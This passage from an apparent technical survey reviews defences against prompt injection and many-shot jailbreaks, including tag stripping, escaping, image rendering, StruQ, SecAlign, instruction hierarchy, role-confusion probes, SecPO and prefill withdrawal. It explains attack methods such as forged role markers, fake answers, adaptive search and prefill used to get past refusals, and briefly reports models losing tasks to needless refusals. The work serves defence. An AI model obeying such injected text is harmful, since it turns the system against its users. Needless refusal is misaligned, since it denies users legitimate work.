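| Original, imitation tags | −0.046 | −0.011 | −0.025 | −0.062 |
| Fine-tuned, real tags | −0.029 | 0.036 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Fine-tuned, imitation tags | −0.033 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.027 |

Stripping alone flattened the slope on the three harmful sets but not on the insults. Training brought the slope to zero or above on three of the four sets. The exception, oddly, was a set that resembles the training data, where training only halved the slope and adding stripping had no clear further effect. On the other three sets, combining stripping with training made the bad answers less likely overall than training alone did.

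A slope does not show whether the model misbehaves, so the researchers also had it answer the longest attacks, which had 48 shots (28 for the third harmful set). Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each answer was appropriate. The table gives the percentage they approved, averaged over the two judges.

| Attack set | Original, real tags | Original, imitation tags | Fine-tuned, real tags | Fine-tuned, imitation tags |
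|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | 55.0 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 97.5 |
| Harmful 2 | 71.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Harmful 3 | 78.5 | 100.0 | 96.0 | 99.5 |
| Insults | 3.5 | 36.5 | 98.5 | 98.5 |

By this measure, training alone was enough for everything, and stripping alone was enough for the harmful questions. Combining them mainly improved the probabilities, which gave a larger margin of safety than attacks of this length required.

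It is not clear why training flattened the slope here but not for Anil and colleagues. One likely reason is that their training attacks were shorter, stopping at ten shots. If so, the flat slope might not last beyond the lengths in the new training data, which the tests never exceeded. Ackerman and Panickssery worked with a limit of 8,192 tokens, which is short by current standards. For the first harmful set, they projected that the fine-tuned model would start to fail at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. That figure is very rough. By the same arithmetic, the original model should have started to fail after about six shots with imitation tags, yet the judges approved 99% of its answers after 48.

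The training did little measurable damage. On the 400 requests used to test for over-refusal, the fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer of the harmless ones and no fewer of the harmful ones, whereas adversarial fine-tuning often makes models refuse more harmless requests. The model's MT-Bench score held up, as did its performance on a task it could learn only from examples in the prompt.

Long harmless conversations were the one weak spot. One judge rated 88% of the fine-tuned model's replies appropriate, compared with 93% of the original's, and the other rated 69% and 78% appropriate. Neither drop was statistically significant, but the samples were too small to rule out a real loss. When the judges saw both models' replies side by side, they preferred the original's. In two of the three printed examples, the fine-tuned model had replaced a formatted list with a plain paragraph.

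### What web escaping does to role markers

Developers often build prompts with a templating engine, a program that inserts a value such as a customer's email into a prepared text. Most of these engines were made for web pages, where a stranger's text might contain code that the browser would run. They guard against this by escaping, which replaces HTML's special characters with harmless codes. A browser displays the code for an angle bracket as an angle bracket but does not treat it as the start of a command.

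Handlebars is a widely used template engine and the default format for prompt templates in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for AI applications. It escapes values in double braces and inserts values in triple braces raw. Its documentation describes the double-brace form as the safe one. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) tested whether this escaping also protects a prompt.

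Handlebars escapes angle brackets, quotation marks, ampersands and equals signs, but not square brackets, colons or hash signs, which aren't dangerous in HTML. Escaping therefore breaks the markers of ChatML and Llama 3, which contain angle brackets. It doesn't change the markers of older formats that label speakers with a word and a colon, or Markdown headings, which start with hash signs. Llama 2 uses both square and angle brackets, so escaping breaks only some of its markers.

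Rashidi then tested whether the difference mattered to real models, using 16 scenarios such as summarising a document or sorting email. In each, the developer's instructions contained a secret that the model was not to reveal. The attacker controlled only the inserted text and tried to make the model either print a chosen code word instead of doing its task or disclose the secret. Rashidi ran each attack with seven kinds of marker, both raw and escaped, three times on each of four models. Including checks that contained no attack, there were 5,760 trials, which cost $1.63 in total.

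The next table shows the percentage of code-word attacks that succeeded on GPT-4o mini. The effect is clearest in this 2024 model because the attack worked on it only some of the time.

| Markers in the attack | Kinds that survive escaping | Raw | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 88 | 90 |
| Markdown headings | 2 of 2 | 88 | 88 |
| Speaker labels with colons | 2 of 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 2 | 2 of 6 | 33 | 0 |
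| ChatML | 0 of 2 | 15 | 10 |
| Llama 3 | 0 of 3 | 56 | 12 |
| XML tags | 0 of 4 | 94 | 75 |

Escaping helped only against formats whose markers it alters, and sometimes not by much. Three quarters of the attacks with XML tags still worked, probably because the model could still read the words between the escape codes. Attacks with speaker labels succeeded every time, with or without escaping, so escaping gives no protection on this model against an attacker who can choose the format.

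Escaping lowered the code-word attack's average success rate across all formats from 68% to 54% on GPT-4o mini and from 97% to 91% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The drop from 96% to 94% on GPT-4.1 mini could be chance. Attempts to extract the secret succeeded less often, at most 35% of the time on any model, and escaping made no statistically significant difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly everything with or without escaping, so the choice of model mattered far more than escaping did.

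These figures may understate the benefit of escaping on other systems. Rashidi sent each filled-in template as one user message through a commercial interface, where the markers arrived as ordinary text. On a server whose tokenizer turns typed markers into control tokens, escaping would also keep any marker that contains an angle bracket from becoming one. The study did not measure whether text full of HTML codes makes a model worse at its legitimate task.

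Rashidi advises developers to leave escaping on, since it takes no extra effort, but not to rely on it to prevent prompt injection. Rashidi also advises them to neutralise the markers of the format their model uses, to be suspicious of anything inserted unescaped, and to use either a defence that separates instructions from data or a model trained to rank them. Other templating engines escape different characters, so developers who use them need to check which markers they leave intact.

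### Turning untrusted text into a picture

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) describes Pictionary, a defence for models that accept images as well as text. The software around the model leaves every character in place but draws each tool result or attached document as black letters on a white page, and sends the picture instead of the text. The system prompt, the user's request and the tool descriptions remain text.

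Rendering input as an image removes control tokens because only the text tokenizer can produce them. A different part of the model converts patches of the image's pixels into vectors, so a forged marker arrives as a picture of its characters. The result resembles that of the source-aware encoder, but the developer doesn't need access to the tokenizer.

Pictionary also weakens injections that contain no markers. Zhang and colleagues gave six models two conflicting instructions at once, one as text and one in an image, such as "answer in French" and "answer in German". The models followed the text instruction 2 to 300 times as often as the image instruction, though they followed either kind almost perfectly when it was given alone. The likely reason is that developers mostly use text to teach models to follow instructions, and mostly use images as things to describe.

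Tests on base models partly support this. Before instruction tuning, 2.4% of text injections and no image injections succeeded against Qwen3.5-9B. After tuning, 69.0% of text injections and 4.8% of image injections did. But the base version of a larger model, InternVL3.5-38B, already had success rates of 50.0% for text and 2.4% for images, so tuning widens the gap between text and images but is not its only cause.

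### Pictionary against fixed and adaptive attacks

The main evaluation tested ten models against seven fixed attacks, one of which used forged chat markers. A case counted as a success for the attacker if any of the seven worked. When the attack was in a document the user supplied, rendering input as pictures lowered the success rate from 75.0% to zero on GPT-5.4 mini and from 80.4% to 7.1% on Kimi-K2.6. On Grok 4.3, the rate fell only from 100% to 64.3%.

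Zhang and colleagues then tested adaptive attacks. One program used reinforcement learning to write short additions to an attack, and another searched for whole new attacks and refined them using the model's responses. Seven human experts also spent 144 hours devising attacks, for about $20,000. The researchers pooled every attack that had worked, including those developed specifically against pictures, and tested them on six models. The table gives success rates on AgentDojo in per cent. The fixed attacks cover 130 cases of four kinds, and the pooled attacks cover at most 45 banking cases.

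| Model | Fixed, text | Fixed, picture | Pooled, text | Pooled, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 97.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 19.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2 | 7.7 | 83.3 | 31.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8 | 12.3 | 77.8 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0 | 49.2 | 100.0 | 97.8 |

The defence worked well on Claude Haiku 4.5, where the pooled attacks succeeded in nearly every case when the input was text and in fewer than one in ten when it was pictures. In these runs, Haiku had a system prompt telling it to act without asking for clarification. Under the default prompt the reported attacks failed, often because Haiku stopped to ask. On Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, pictures nearly halved the success of the fixed attacks but made almost no difference against the pooled attacks. The drops on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5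 appear to be one case each out of 42, so there is little evidence that pictures help the models that were already hardest to attack.

Pictionary did much better than programs that clean text by looking for injections. On documents with three attacks that one of the search programs had found, it held the attack success rate to 3.6% on each of three models. DataFilter, a model that rewrites documents to remove injected instructions, held the rate to between 12.5% and 32.1%. PromptLocate, which finds and deletes injected instructions, was hardly better than no defence. Nobody had adapted the attacks to any of these defences.

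### The price in accuracy and computing

Models sometimes misread text rendered as a picture. On pages from AgentDojo, each of the ten models transcribed at least 97.2% of words correctly, but Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 92.7% of the words containing digits or parts of addresses exactly right. Long account numbers were the usual problem. Misreading may also explain why a few attacks failed, since a transfer to a misread account does not count as a success. Counting attempts with wrong details as successes raised the attack success rate against pictures by up to 6.2 percentage points.

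In simulated customer service, rendering every tool result as an image reduced task success by between 0.9 and 2.1 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the drop was larger for two models, from 66% to 56% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 66% to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5, while Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 65%. To change a line of code, the agent has to quote the existing line exactly, and one wrong character makes the edit fail. The share of Haiku's edits that failed in this way rose from 0.8% to 37.4%, though the model could try again.

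The layout of the images also matters. On tasks with long tool results, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite completed 83% with text, 70% when the software split each result into page images, and 20% when it squeezed each result into a single tall image. Anthropic's interface rejected the tallest images.

A typical tool result in the customer-service test is about 60 tokens as text, while a page-sized picture is billed as 700 to 1,350 tokens. The rest of the prompt costs the same as before, so the total cost of a task rose by only 26% to 55%.

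Pictionary cannot protect an agent from material that is already an image, such as a screenshot or a scanned document. It also defends against injection, not against harmful requests. Models often answer harmful requests in an image that they would refuse as text, so a user might get around refusals by putting the request in an attached document. The injection tests do not measure this risk.

The protection may also weaken as developers train models to act on visual input, for example to operate a computer from its screen. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three open-weight models on 12,379 harmless instructions rendered as images. Injections in images then succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often, although the training data contained no attacks.

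### Pairing stripping with training

Stripping and escaping share a weakness, since a filter matches known markers but models also respond to near-copies. In tests of many-shot jailbreaking, Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant tags, replaced them with "Question" and "Answer", and translated the dialogue into another language. None of these changes noticeably slowed the attack's gains from extra shots, and if anything they made it more effective.

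Ackerman and Panickssery therefore combined stripping with training. Stripping removes the real tags, which they suspected made the pattern in the invented dialogue more obvious to the model. Training prepares the model for the imitation tags that an attacker will use instead. The training prompts used random tags, which made it harder for the model to learn a fixed list, and some prompts changed tags partway through. Training was necessary because, in the tests with insults, the original model still replied inappropriately to prompts with imitation tags in nearly two thirds of cases. The fine-tuned model did so in fewer than 2%.

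The researchers had first tried to tell the model who had written each part of the text by adding a "user" or "assistant" signal to its internal activations. The signal was either too weak to stop the attack or strong enough to disturb normal use. Training the model to predict the invented assistant's messages as well as its own final reply flattened the slopes very well, but the researchers abandoned that version because the model might have learned the bad behaviour from those messages.

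Training also gives some protection to open-weight models, whose users can leave out the step that deletes tags.

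## Training models to keep instructions and data apart

Cleaning a web page can remove forged markers but leaves plainly worded instructions in place. A developer can also give untrusted text its own place in the chat template and train the model not to follow instructions that appear there. By 2025, models trained this way resisted nearly every fixed attack in the standard tests, but the strongest adaptive attacks succeeded against them 79% to 95% of the time. A version from October 2026 lowered that rate to between 2% and 13% by training on much stronger attacks and correcting a fault in the training objective.

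### StruQ: a separate channel for data

Early payphones had a similar flaw. When a caller hung up, the phone signaled this to the exchange by playing a tone on the same line that carried the voice. A toy whistle from a cereal box produced the same tone, and callers used it to get free calls until telephone companies separated the control signals from the speech. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) proposed the same remedy for language models. The developer's instruction and the outside data enter as separate inputs, and three measures keep them apart.

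1. *Reserved delimiters.* StruQ starts from an older text format that labels each part with hash marks, a word such as "instruction" or "input", and a colon. It replaces these with five new control tokens. Each one begins with the embedding of the text it replaces, because the fine-tuning was not enough to learn a useful embedding from nothing.
2. *A filter.* Software in front of the model deletes from the data any text that would become one of these tokens, along with any pair of hash marks. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, since removing one marker can push the two halves of another together.
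3. *Training on injected examples.* A base model then goes through instruction tuning on examples that each have an instruction, some data and an answer. Half stay as they are. In a quarter, the trainer adds another example's instruction to the end of the data. In the last quarter, the data also contains imitation delimiters and a fake answer, so that the first task looks finished before the new instruction arrives. (Examples that have no data stay unchanged.)

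The training target is always the answer to the developer's instruction. If $x'$ is the input with the injection and $y$ is that answer, training minimises $-\log f_\theta(y \mid x')$.

The injected instructions come from the same data set as the genuine ones, so the model must distinguish them by position rather than content. BIPIA, a similar defence, used injected instructions that differed in kind from the genuine ones and had no filter. When Chen and colleagues tested it, a simple command to ignore the earlier instructions still worked 54% of the time, and the model's usefulness score had halved. The two defences also differ in other ways, so the choice of injections may not fully explain these results.

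The StruQ tests used Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, two base models from 2023, and measured how often attacks made them print a fixed word in 208 examples. A fake answer followed by a new instruction, written in the model's real delimiters, succeeded 96% of the time on both undefended models and never on the defended ones. No handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time on the defended models. The defense barely changed usefulness, which went from 67.2% to 67.6% on Llama and from 80.0% to 78.7% on Mistral. Prompting alone was much less effective. On Llama, the same attack still worked 83% of the time when the prompt warned the model not to obey instructions in the data, and 39% of the time when the prompt repeated the task after the data.

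StruQ also resisted imitation delimiters, which defeat a filter used alone. Variants with typos, different capitalization or synonyms worked 61% to 93% of the time on the undefended models and at most 1% on the defended ones. But the researchers chose these types of variant in advance, whereas the attackers who got past the source-aware encoder searched for substitutes. Training a model instead to return an error whenever the delimiters looked wrong made it reject some clean requests, and the best handwritten attack worked on it 70% of the time, compared with 41% on the undefended model.

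Automated attacks were a bigger problem. TAP, in which a language model writes and revises an injection for each case, still succeeded 9% of the time on Llama and 36% on Mistral. GCG, which needs the model's weights, succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral. Many of TAP's injections were closely related to the developer's task, while the injections in StruQ's training were unrelated to it.

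### SecAlign: training against the wrong answer

StruQ's loss rewards the right answer but has no term for the attacker's. There are $V^L$ possible replies of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, so making one more likely doesn't necessarily make another particular reply much less likely. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains on pairs of answers, with a right answer $y$ to the developer's instruction and a wrong answer $\hat y$ to the injected one. Each injected instruction comes from another training example, whose existing answer serves as the wrong answer, so nobody has to write one.

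The objective is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for training on preferences:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{f_\theta(y \mid x')}{f_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x')} - \beta \log \frac{f_\theta(\hat y \mid x')}{f_{\text{ref}}(\hat y \mid x')}\right).$$

Here $f_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ is the same squeezing function as in the header probe, and $\beta$ is a constant, set to 0.1. Each fraction is the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. The loss falls as the right answer's fraction grows relative to the wrong one's, and the comparison with $f_{\text{ref}}$ discourages the model from changing too much. On Llama 7B, StruQ's training lowered the average log probability of the wrong answer to about −140, and SecAlign's to about −300.

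Chen and colleagues then ran three automated attacks and reported the highest success rate. On Llama 3 8B, it was 97% without a defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. On Mistral 7B, the figures were 89%, 27% and 1%. They took this as evidence that SecAlign generalises to attacks not yet invented.

### Meta-SecAlign and the empty replies

That first round of tests did not include agents. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B and found that it ruined the model for agent work. The table shows the results in per cent. WASP tests agents that browse the web, GPQA is a set of hard science questions, and SEP hides a different instruction in each of about 9,100 short tasks.

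| Measure | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8 | 6.2 | 84.5 |
| WASP tasks completed | 62.2 | 45.9 | 59.5 |
| GPQA questions correct | 50.0 | 46.0 | 48.0 |
| AgentDojo attacks | 14.7 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| InjecAgent attacks | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| SEP attacks | 99.7 | 12.4 | 4.0 |

SecAlign always put the injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. When an agent starts work, the last instruction is the user's request, so the model returned an empty reply. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning of the data. That change alone raised the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 15.5% to 84.5%.

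The second change was the source of the training answers. SecAlign took them from an old OpenAI model, while Meta-SecAlign uses the undefended model's own answers. Its answer to the clean example serves as $y$, and its answer to the injected instruction alone serves as $\hat y$. Using answers from GPT-5, a stronger model, raised the success rate of SEP attacks from 4.0% to 36.2%, probably because training then partly taught the model to imitate GPT-5's style.

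The improvement on AgentDojo over the undefended model is specific to this Llama model, which tended to produce unusable tool calls or repeat them in a loop. On three other models, the same training lowered the score by between 1 and 2.1 points. Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model could still work with text that contains instructions. It reworded imperative sentences without obeying them 78.9% of the time, against 19.8% for the undefended model.

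GCG still succeeded against the 70-billion-parameter model 47.1% of the time, only slightly below the 53.8% for SecAlign. The paper states that strong adaptive attacks still work.

### The instruction hierarchy

Two channels are too few for many products, in which a provider, a developer, a user and several tools all supply text. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the roles and trains the model to follow the higher one when instructions conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also at OpenAI, define it precisely. Let $A_0$ be all possible replies and $C_i$ the replies that the instructions of role $i$ allow, counting down from system through developer and user to tool. The replies still open to the model after role $i$ are

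$$A_i = A_{i-1} \cap C_i, \quad \text{or simply } A_{i-1} \text{ where that would leave no reply.}$$

Under the instruction hierarchy, a user can ask for an answer in French unless the system message or the developer has forbidden it. StruQ is stricter, since no instruction in its data channel counts. Read literally, the hierarchy would even let a web page add a step to the agent's task if the step doesn't contradict any higher-priority instruction. OpenAI's Model Spec rules this out by giving tool output no authority by default.

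Training a model to follow the hierarchy is difficult because the model may fail when a task is too hard rather than because it obeyed the wrong role, a judge model may misgrade subtle conflicts, and refusing everything can earn a high score. IH-Challenge therefore uses easy tasks that a short program can grade, such as keeping a PIN secret or replying only in a given data format. During reinforcement learning, a second model with no safety training writes the conflicting message, tests it on the current version of the model being trained, and revises it based on the grade, up to a fixed number of tries. Some tasks are harmless requests that only look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. Without these tasks, the trained model's score for avoiding over-refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness in conversations about sensitive subjects fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

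Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini in this way. Its average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections it rose from 44% to 100%, but on a public set only from 88% to 91%. The model's replies got slightly worse by other measures. Judges preferred them to those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 71% of the time before the training and 66% after.

The most informative test used 127 paid workers, who could keep revising their attacks. They usually shared a $510 bounty for each pairing of system and task type.

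| System | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken (%) | Successful attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 32.8 | 36.2 | 1.5 |
| After training | 52.4 | 11.7 | 0.4 |
| After training, with a monitor | 43.1 | 7.1 | 0.2 |

The training made a large difference against people who adapted their attacks, which is better evidence than any fixed test. It did not hold up against an attacking model that the researchers trained by reinforcement learning against the finished defender. The attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing, although the monitor, a second copy of the trained model that checks each reply for violations, slowed the increase.

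*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) creates training examples from pairs of conflicting instructions for processing a text. Each instruction has a matching Python program, and running the two programs produces the preferred and the rejected answer, so no model has to write or judge them.

### Marking the role of every token

A role marker appears once, at the start of a turn, and thousands of tokens may follow it. Some researchers have changed the network's input so that every token carries its role. Wu and colleagues add a learned vector to each token's embedding:

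$$e_i' = e_i + s_{r(i)},$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, $r(i)$ is its role and $s$ is the vector for that role. ASIDE, by Zverev and colleagues, rotates the embeddings of data tokens instead of adding a vector to them. Another method, by Wang and colleagues, puts the role boundaries into the position numbers that tell a model where each token stands. As Zhan and colleagues recount, Wang's group had found that fine-tuned models guessed roles from shortcuts such as the kind of task and how near a text was to the start.

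In all three methods the server assigns the role, and nothing an attacker types can change it. This guarantee is stronger than a filter's because it covers all the text in a message, not just the markers. But it ensures only that the role information reaches the network, and how much the model relies on that information depends on training. Ackerman and Panickssery's role signal, described earlier, had this problem. The *SecAlign* team could not compare its method with Wu's because Wu's group had published no official code.

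### The objection from role confusion

Every defence so far assumes that a model which knows the true source of a text will treat it accordingly. Ye and colleagues (ICML 2026) argue that models mostly do not track the true source and instead infer who is speaking from how the text sounds, which an attacker controls.

To measure this, they took neutral passages from the web and wrapped each one in the tags of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They then trained a linear probe to tell from a token's activation which tags surrounded it. Because the passages were identical in every role, the probe could learn only the tags' effect on the activations, not differences in style. For any token, the probe gives the probability that the model represents that token as belonging to each role.

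The table shows how strongly the probe registered the reasoning passages as the model's own reasoning in a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, under three conditions.

| Tags on the conversation | Average probability of "reasoning" (%) |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85 |
| No tags | 83 |
| Everything tagged as the user's text | 85 |

The first experiment shows that the probe works on real dialogue, which it had never seen, with the user's text scoring only 3%. The second shows that text written in the style of reasoning produces the same internal signal as the reasoning tag. In the third, the style and the tag conflict, and the style overrides the tag, with the probability of "user" at only 2%.

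The last test used only one conversation, so Ye and colleagues repeated it on 200 real conversations and four open-weight models, this time tagging the users' messages as tool output, where prompt injections usually arrive. The messages still registered as user text with a probability of 76% to 88%, and as tool output with a probability of at most 20%.

The probe's scores also predict whether an attack will succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the command stayed the same but the surrounding words varied. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command scored lowest as user text and 70% of the time when it scored highest. Some of the most effective framings stated that the user had written what followed. Another attack, in which the injected text imitated the model's own reasoning, succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% of the time when a second model had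 reworded the same argument in a different style.

If this is right, reserved delimiters and filters solve only part of the problem. They ensure that the tag around a text is genuine, but that helps little if the model identifies the text's role by its style. Ranking the roles does not help either if the model confuses them. Ye and colleagues conclude that today's models resist injections mainly by recognising attacks they have seen before. A model that relies on this has to treat every suspicious-looking request with caution, including the user's own.

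The conclusion seems too strong for two reasons. First, in the tokenizer experiments of Zhan and colleagues, most of the success of forged turns came from control tokens on three of four model families, so tags do influence what models do. Both findings can be true if a control token can make a model treat the text after it as a new speaker's turn, while style determines how the model reads the text between tokens. Second, none of the four probed models had been trained like Meta-SecAlign, which reserves a role for untrusted data. The probes show that ordinary training leaves roles and style entangled, but they don't rule out that other training could separate them.

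### Attackers who move second

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested published defences against adaptive attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). According to Ye's summary, human attackers and adaptive programs routinely succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models with almost perfect scores on standard tests.

Nasr's group did not release its code, so Chen, Peng and colleagues rebuilt one of its attacks in *SecPO* (2026), and a member of Nasr's group confirmed the reproduction. A language model proposes injections, a judge scores the results, and the program creates new candidates from the best ones, with up to 800 tries per case. On 80 AgentDojo cases, the attack succeeded 81.3% of the time against an undefended Qwen3.6-27B and 78.8% of the time against the same model with Meta-SecAlign's training. Against a fixed attack, that training had reduced the success rate from 26.9% to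 2.2%.

The SecPO team found two faults in the earlier method. One is in the DPO objective, which holds the new model close to the undefended one on injected inputs, exactly where the undefended model misbehaves. An ideal model would respond to an injected input $x'$ just as the undefended model responds to the clean input $x$. No such model exists, but a trainer who made $x'$ by adding an injection to $x$ can work out its answers by running the undefended model on $x$. The new loss is

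$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{f_\theta(y \mid x')}{f_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{f_\theta(\hat y \mid x')}{f_{\text{ref}}(\hat y \mid x)}\right).$$

The new loss only replaces $x'$ with $x$ in the two denominators. The undefended model already gives the attacker's answer a high probability on an injected input, so under DPO the training eases off after even a modest reduction. That answer is very unlikely on the clean input, so with the new loss the training keeps lowering its probability. For each example, the new loss pushes the model in the same direction as DPO, but it pushes harder on the examples whose injection had most swayed the undefended model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the log probability of the attacker's answer stopped falling at about −400 with DPO and reached about −700 with the new loss.

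Meta-SecAlign's other fault was training only on simple injections. SecPO searches for a strong injection at every training step, trying eight candidates in each of 30 rounds and keeping the best of the 240. Training Llama 3.1 8B this way took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors. The researchers reused the saved injections to train Qwen3.6-27B without a new search. The table gives attack success rates on Qwen3.6-27B in per cent. PISmith is an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, and DTaP is a set of 1,838 difficult agent cases with fixed injections.

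| Attack | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | Stronger training attacks | Stronger attacks and new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, evolving search, 800 tries | 100.0 | 93.7 | 60.9 | 13.3 |
| SEP, TAP, 800 tries | 100.0 | 90.1 | 46.5 | 12.5 |
| SEP, PISmith, 10 tries | 98.1 | 94.0 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| AgentDojo, evolving search, 800 tries | 81.3 | 78.8 | | 8.8 |
| DTaP, fixed | 50.8 | 45.9 | | 7.6 |

Both changes were necessary. The model's average score on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following barely changed, from 88.9% to 89.1%. It also completed as many tasks as before on AgentDyn, which requires an agent to change its plans based on what it reads. Not every hardened model remains as useful. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the AgentDyn tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5, and they attribute much of Claude's shortfall to needless refusals.

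There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The search used in training resembles two of the three kinds of adaptive attack in the tests, though the third, PISmith, works differently and was the least successful. The 8.8% on AgentDojo is seven cases out of 80. The researchers switched off the model's reasoning throughout. A successful attack on AgentDojo cost $34.90 on average, up from $5.92 but still affordable for most attackers.

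The earlier claims that have held up are mostly about usefulness. Meta-SecAlign showed that a developer can train a model to ignore instructions in data while keeping it useful as an agent. StruQ's filter still keeps forged delimiters out, because it depends on software and not on the model's behaviour. SecAlign's claim to generalise to future attacks has not held up, and a low success rate against fixed injections is now weak evidence that any defence of this kind is secure.

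SecPO's results are also hard to reconcile with the charge that models only memorise attacks. The training used short writing and coding tasks, yet the protection carried over to agents with tools. It also carried over to images, which the training did not contain. Instructions that an adaptive attacker wrote on images never succeeded in up to 1,600 tries per case. The team has released each defended model with its undefended original, so anyone could now run Ye's probes on both to see whether the training changed how the model represents roles.

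All of these defences rely on the software that builds the prompt. *SecPO* and *Meta-SecAlign* assume that this software never lets a message break out of its role. Many servers don't guarantee this under the default tokenizer settings described earlier, so an operator needs a source-aware encoder as well as the training.

The attacks that still succeed differ from earlier ones. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP, the agent also completed the user's own task. In one, a project's documentation listed an extra piece of code as a requirement for the tests to pass, and the agent wrote it while making the repair the user had asked for. Chen and colleagues expect later attacks to contain no instructions at all. For example, a false bug report could lead an agent to conclude for itself that it should install the attacker's software. Training a model to ignore instructions in data would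 not address this attack, because the report would contain none.

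## Limits and filters set by the model's provider

Training lowers the chance that a template attack works, but a provider that runs a model on its own servers can rule out some attacks by rejecting the requests they depend on. Anthropic has rejected prefills on its new models since February 2026, though callers can still insert made-up model replies earlier in the conversation. Providers use separate classifiers to catch harmful requests in a valid format. In one of Anthropic's tests, classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. These measures run on the provider's machines, so they don't protect a model that anyone can download.

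### Anthropic's withdrawal of prefill

Anthropic used to recommend prefill. *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a documentation page from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, calls it a "powerful technique" and says that a few prefilled sentences can greatly improve results. A developer who wanted JSON, a common text format for data, could start the reply with an opening brace, and the model would give the data without an introduction. A character's name in brackets helped the model stay in role through a long conversation. In a later version of the page, Anthropic added that prefill did not work with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before it answers.

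Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026 without support for prefill, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. According to Anthropic's current guide, *Prompting best practices*, no model from Claude 4.6 on supports it. The service returns an error if a request to one of these models ends with an unfinished assistant message. Earlier models still accept prefills.

Anthropic gives one reason in the guide, which is that newer models are capable enough, and follow instructions well enough, that prefill is no longer needed for most of its uses. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's testing, mentions the change and describes prefill as "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". But Anthropic does not state in either document that it withdrew prefill to prevent misuse.

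The guide suggests a replacement for each of five uses.

| Earlier use of prefill | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|
| Forcing a format such as JSON, or a label from a fixed list | Structured outputs, a feature that holds the reply to a given schema; for labels, also a tool that accepts only the valid ones |
| Skipping the introduction | An instruction in the system prompt; the developer's software can delete any introduction that still appears |
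| Getting past a needless refusal | A clear request, because Anthropic considers its newer models better at judging what to refuse |
| Continuing an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes the end of the reply and asks the model to go on |
| Refreshing the context in a long conversation | A reminder in the user's turn, or context supplied through a tool |

### What developers lost

For data formats, a schema is stronger than a prefill because it covers the whole reply. A prefill fixed only the first characters, so the model could still break the format later. For the other uses, the replacements are less reliable. Prefilled words always appeared in the reply, but a model can ignore an instruction to begin in a certain way. A model that continues an interrupted reply from a quotation may also repeat or reword part of it.

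The third use in the table is getting past a mistaken refusal. An attacker can use the same technique to get past a correct refusal, and the two requests have the same form, so a provider cannot easily restrict prefill to honest developers.

Removing prefilling from Claude 4.6 broke existing programs. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, ProAndMax complained that there had been no deprecation period and published a wrapper for Anthropic's software library. The wrapper turns a prefill into a system-prompt instruction to start the reply with those words. This probably restores much of the convenience but not the attackers' advantage, because the model has not yet begun to comply and can still refuse.

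Some programs had been sending prefills by accident, because an agent's conversation can end with the model's own message. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes how a framework for building agents now adds a user message in such cases. In June 2026, more than four months after the change, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity was still getting the error and said in the forum thread *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* that more than 70% of requests failed.

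Developers who replaced prefill with a forced tool call had to change their code again. A forced tool call also controls the format of the answer, because the model must fill in a tool's fields. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists forced tool calls among the requests that Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 reject, and recommends structured outputs or a strict schema for the tool instead.

### Invented history

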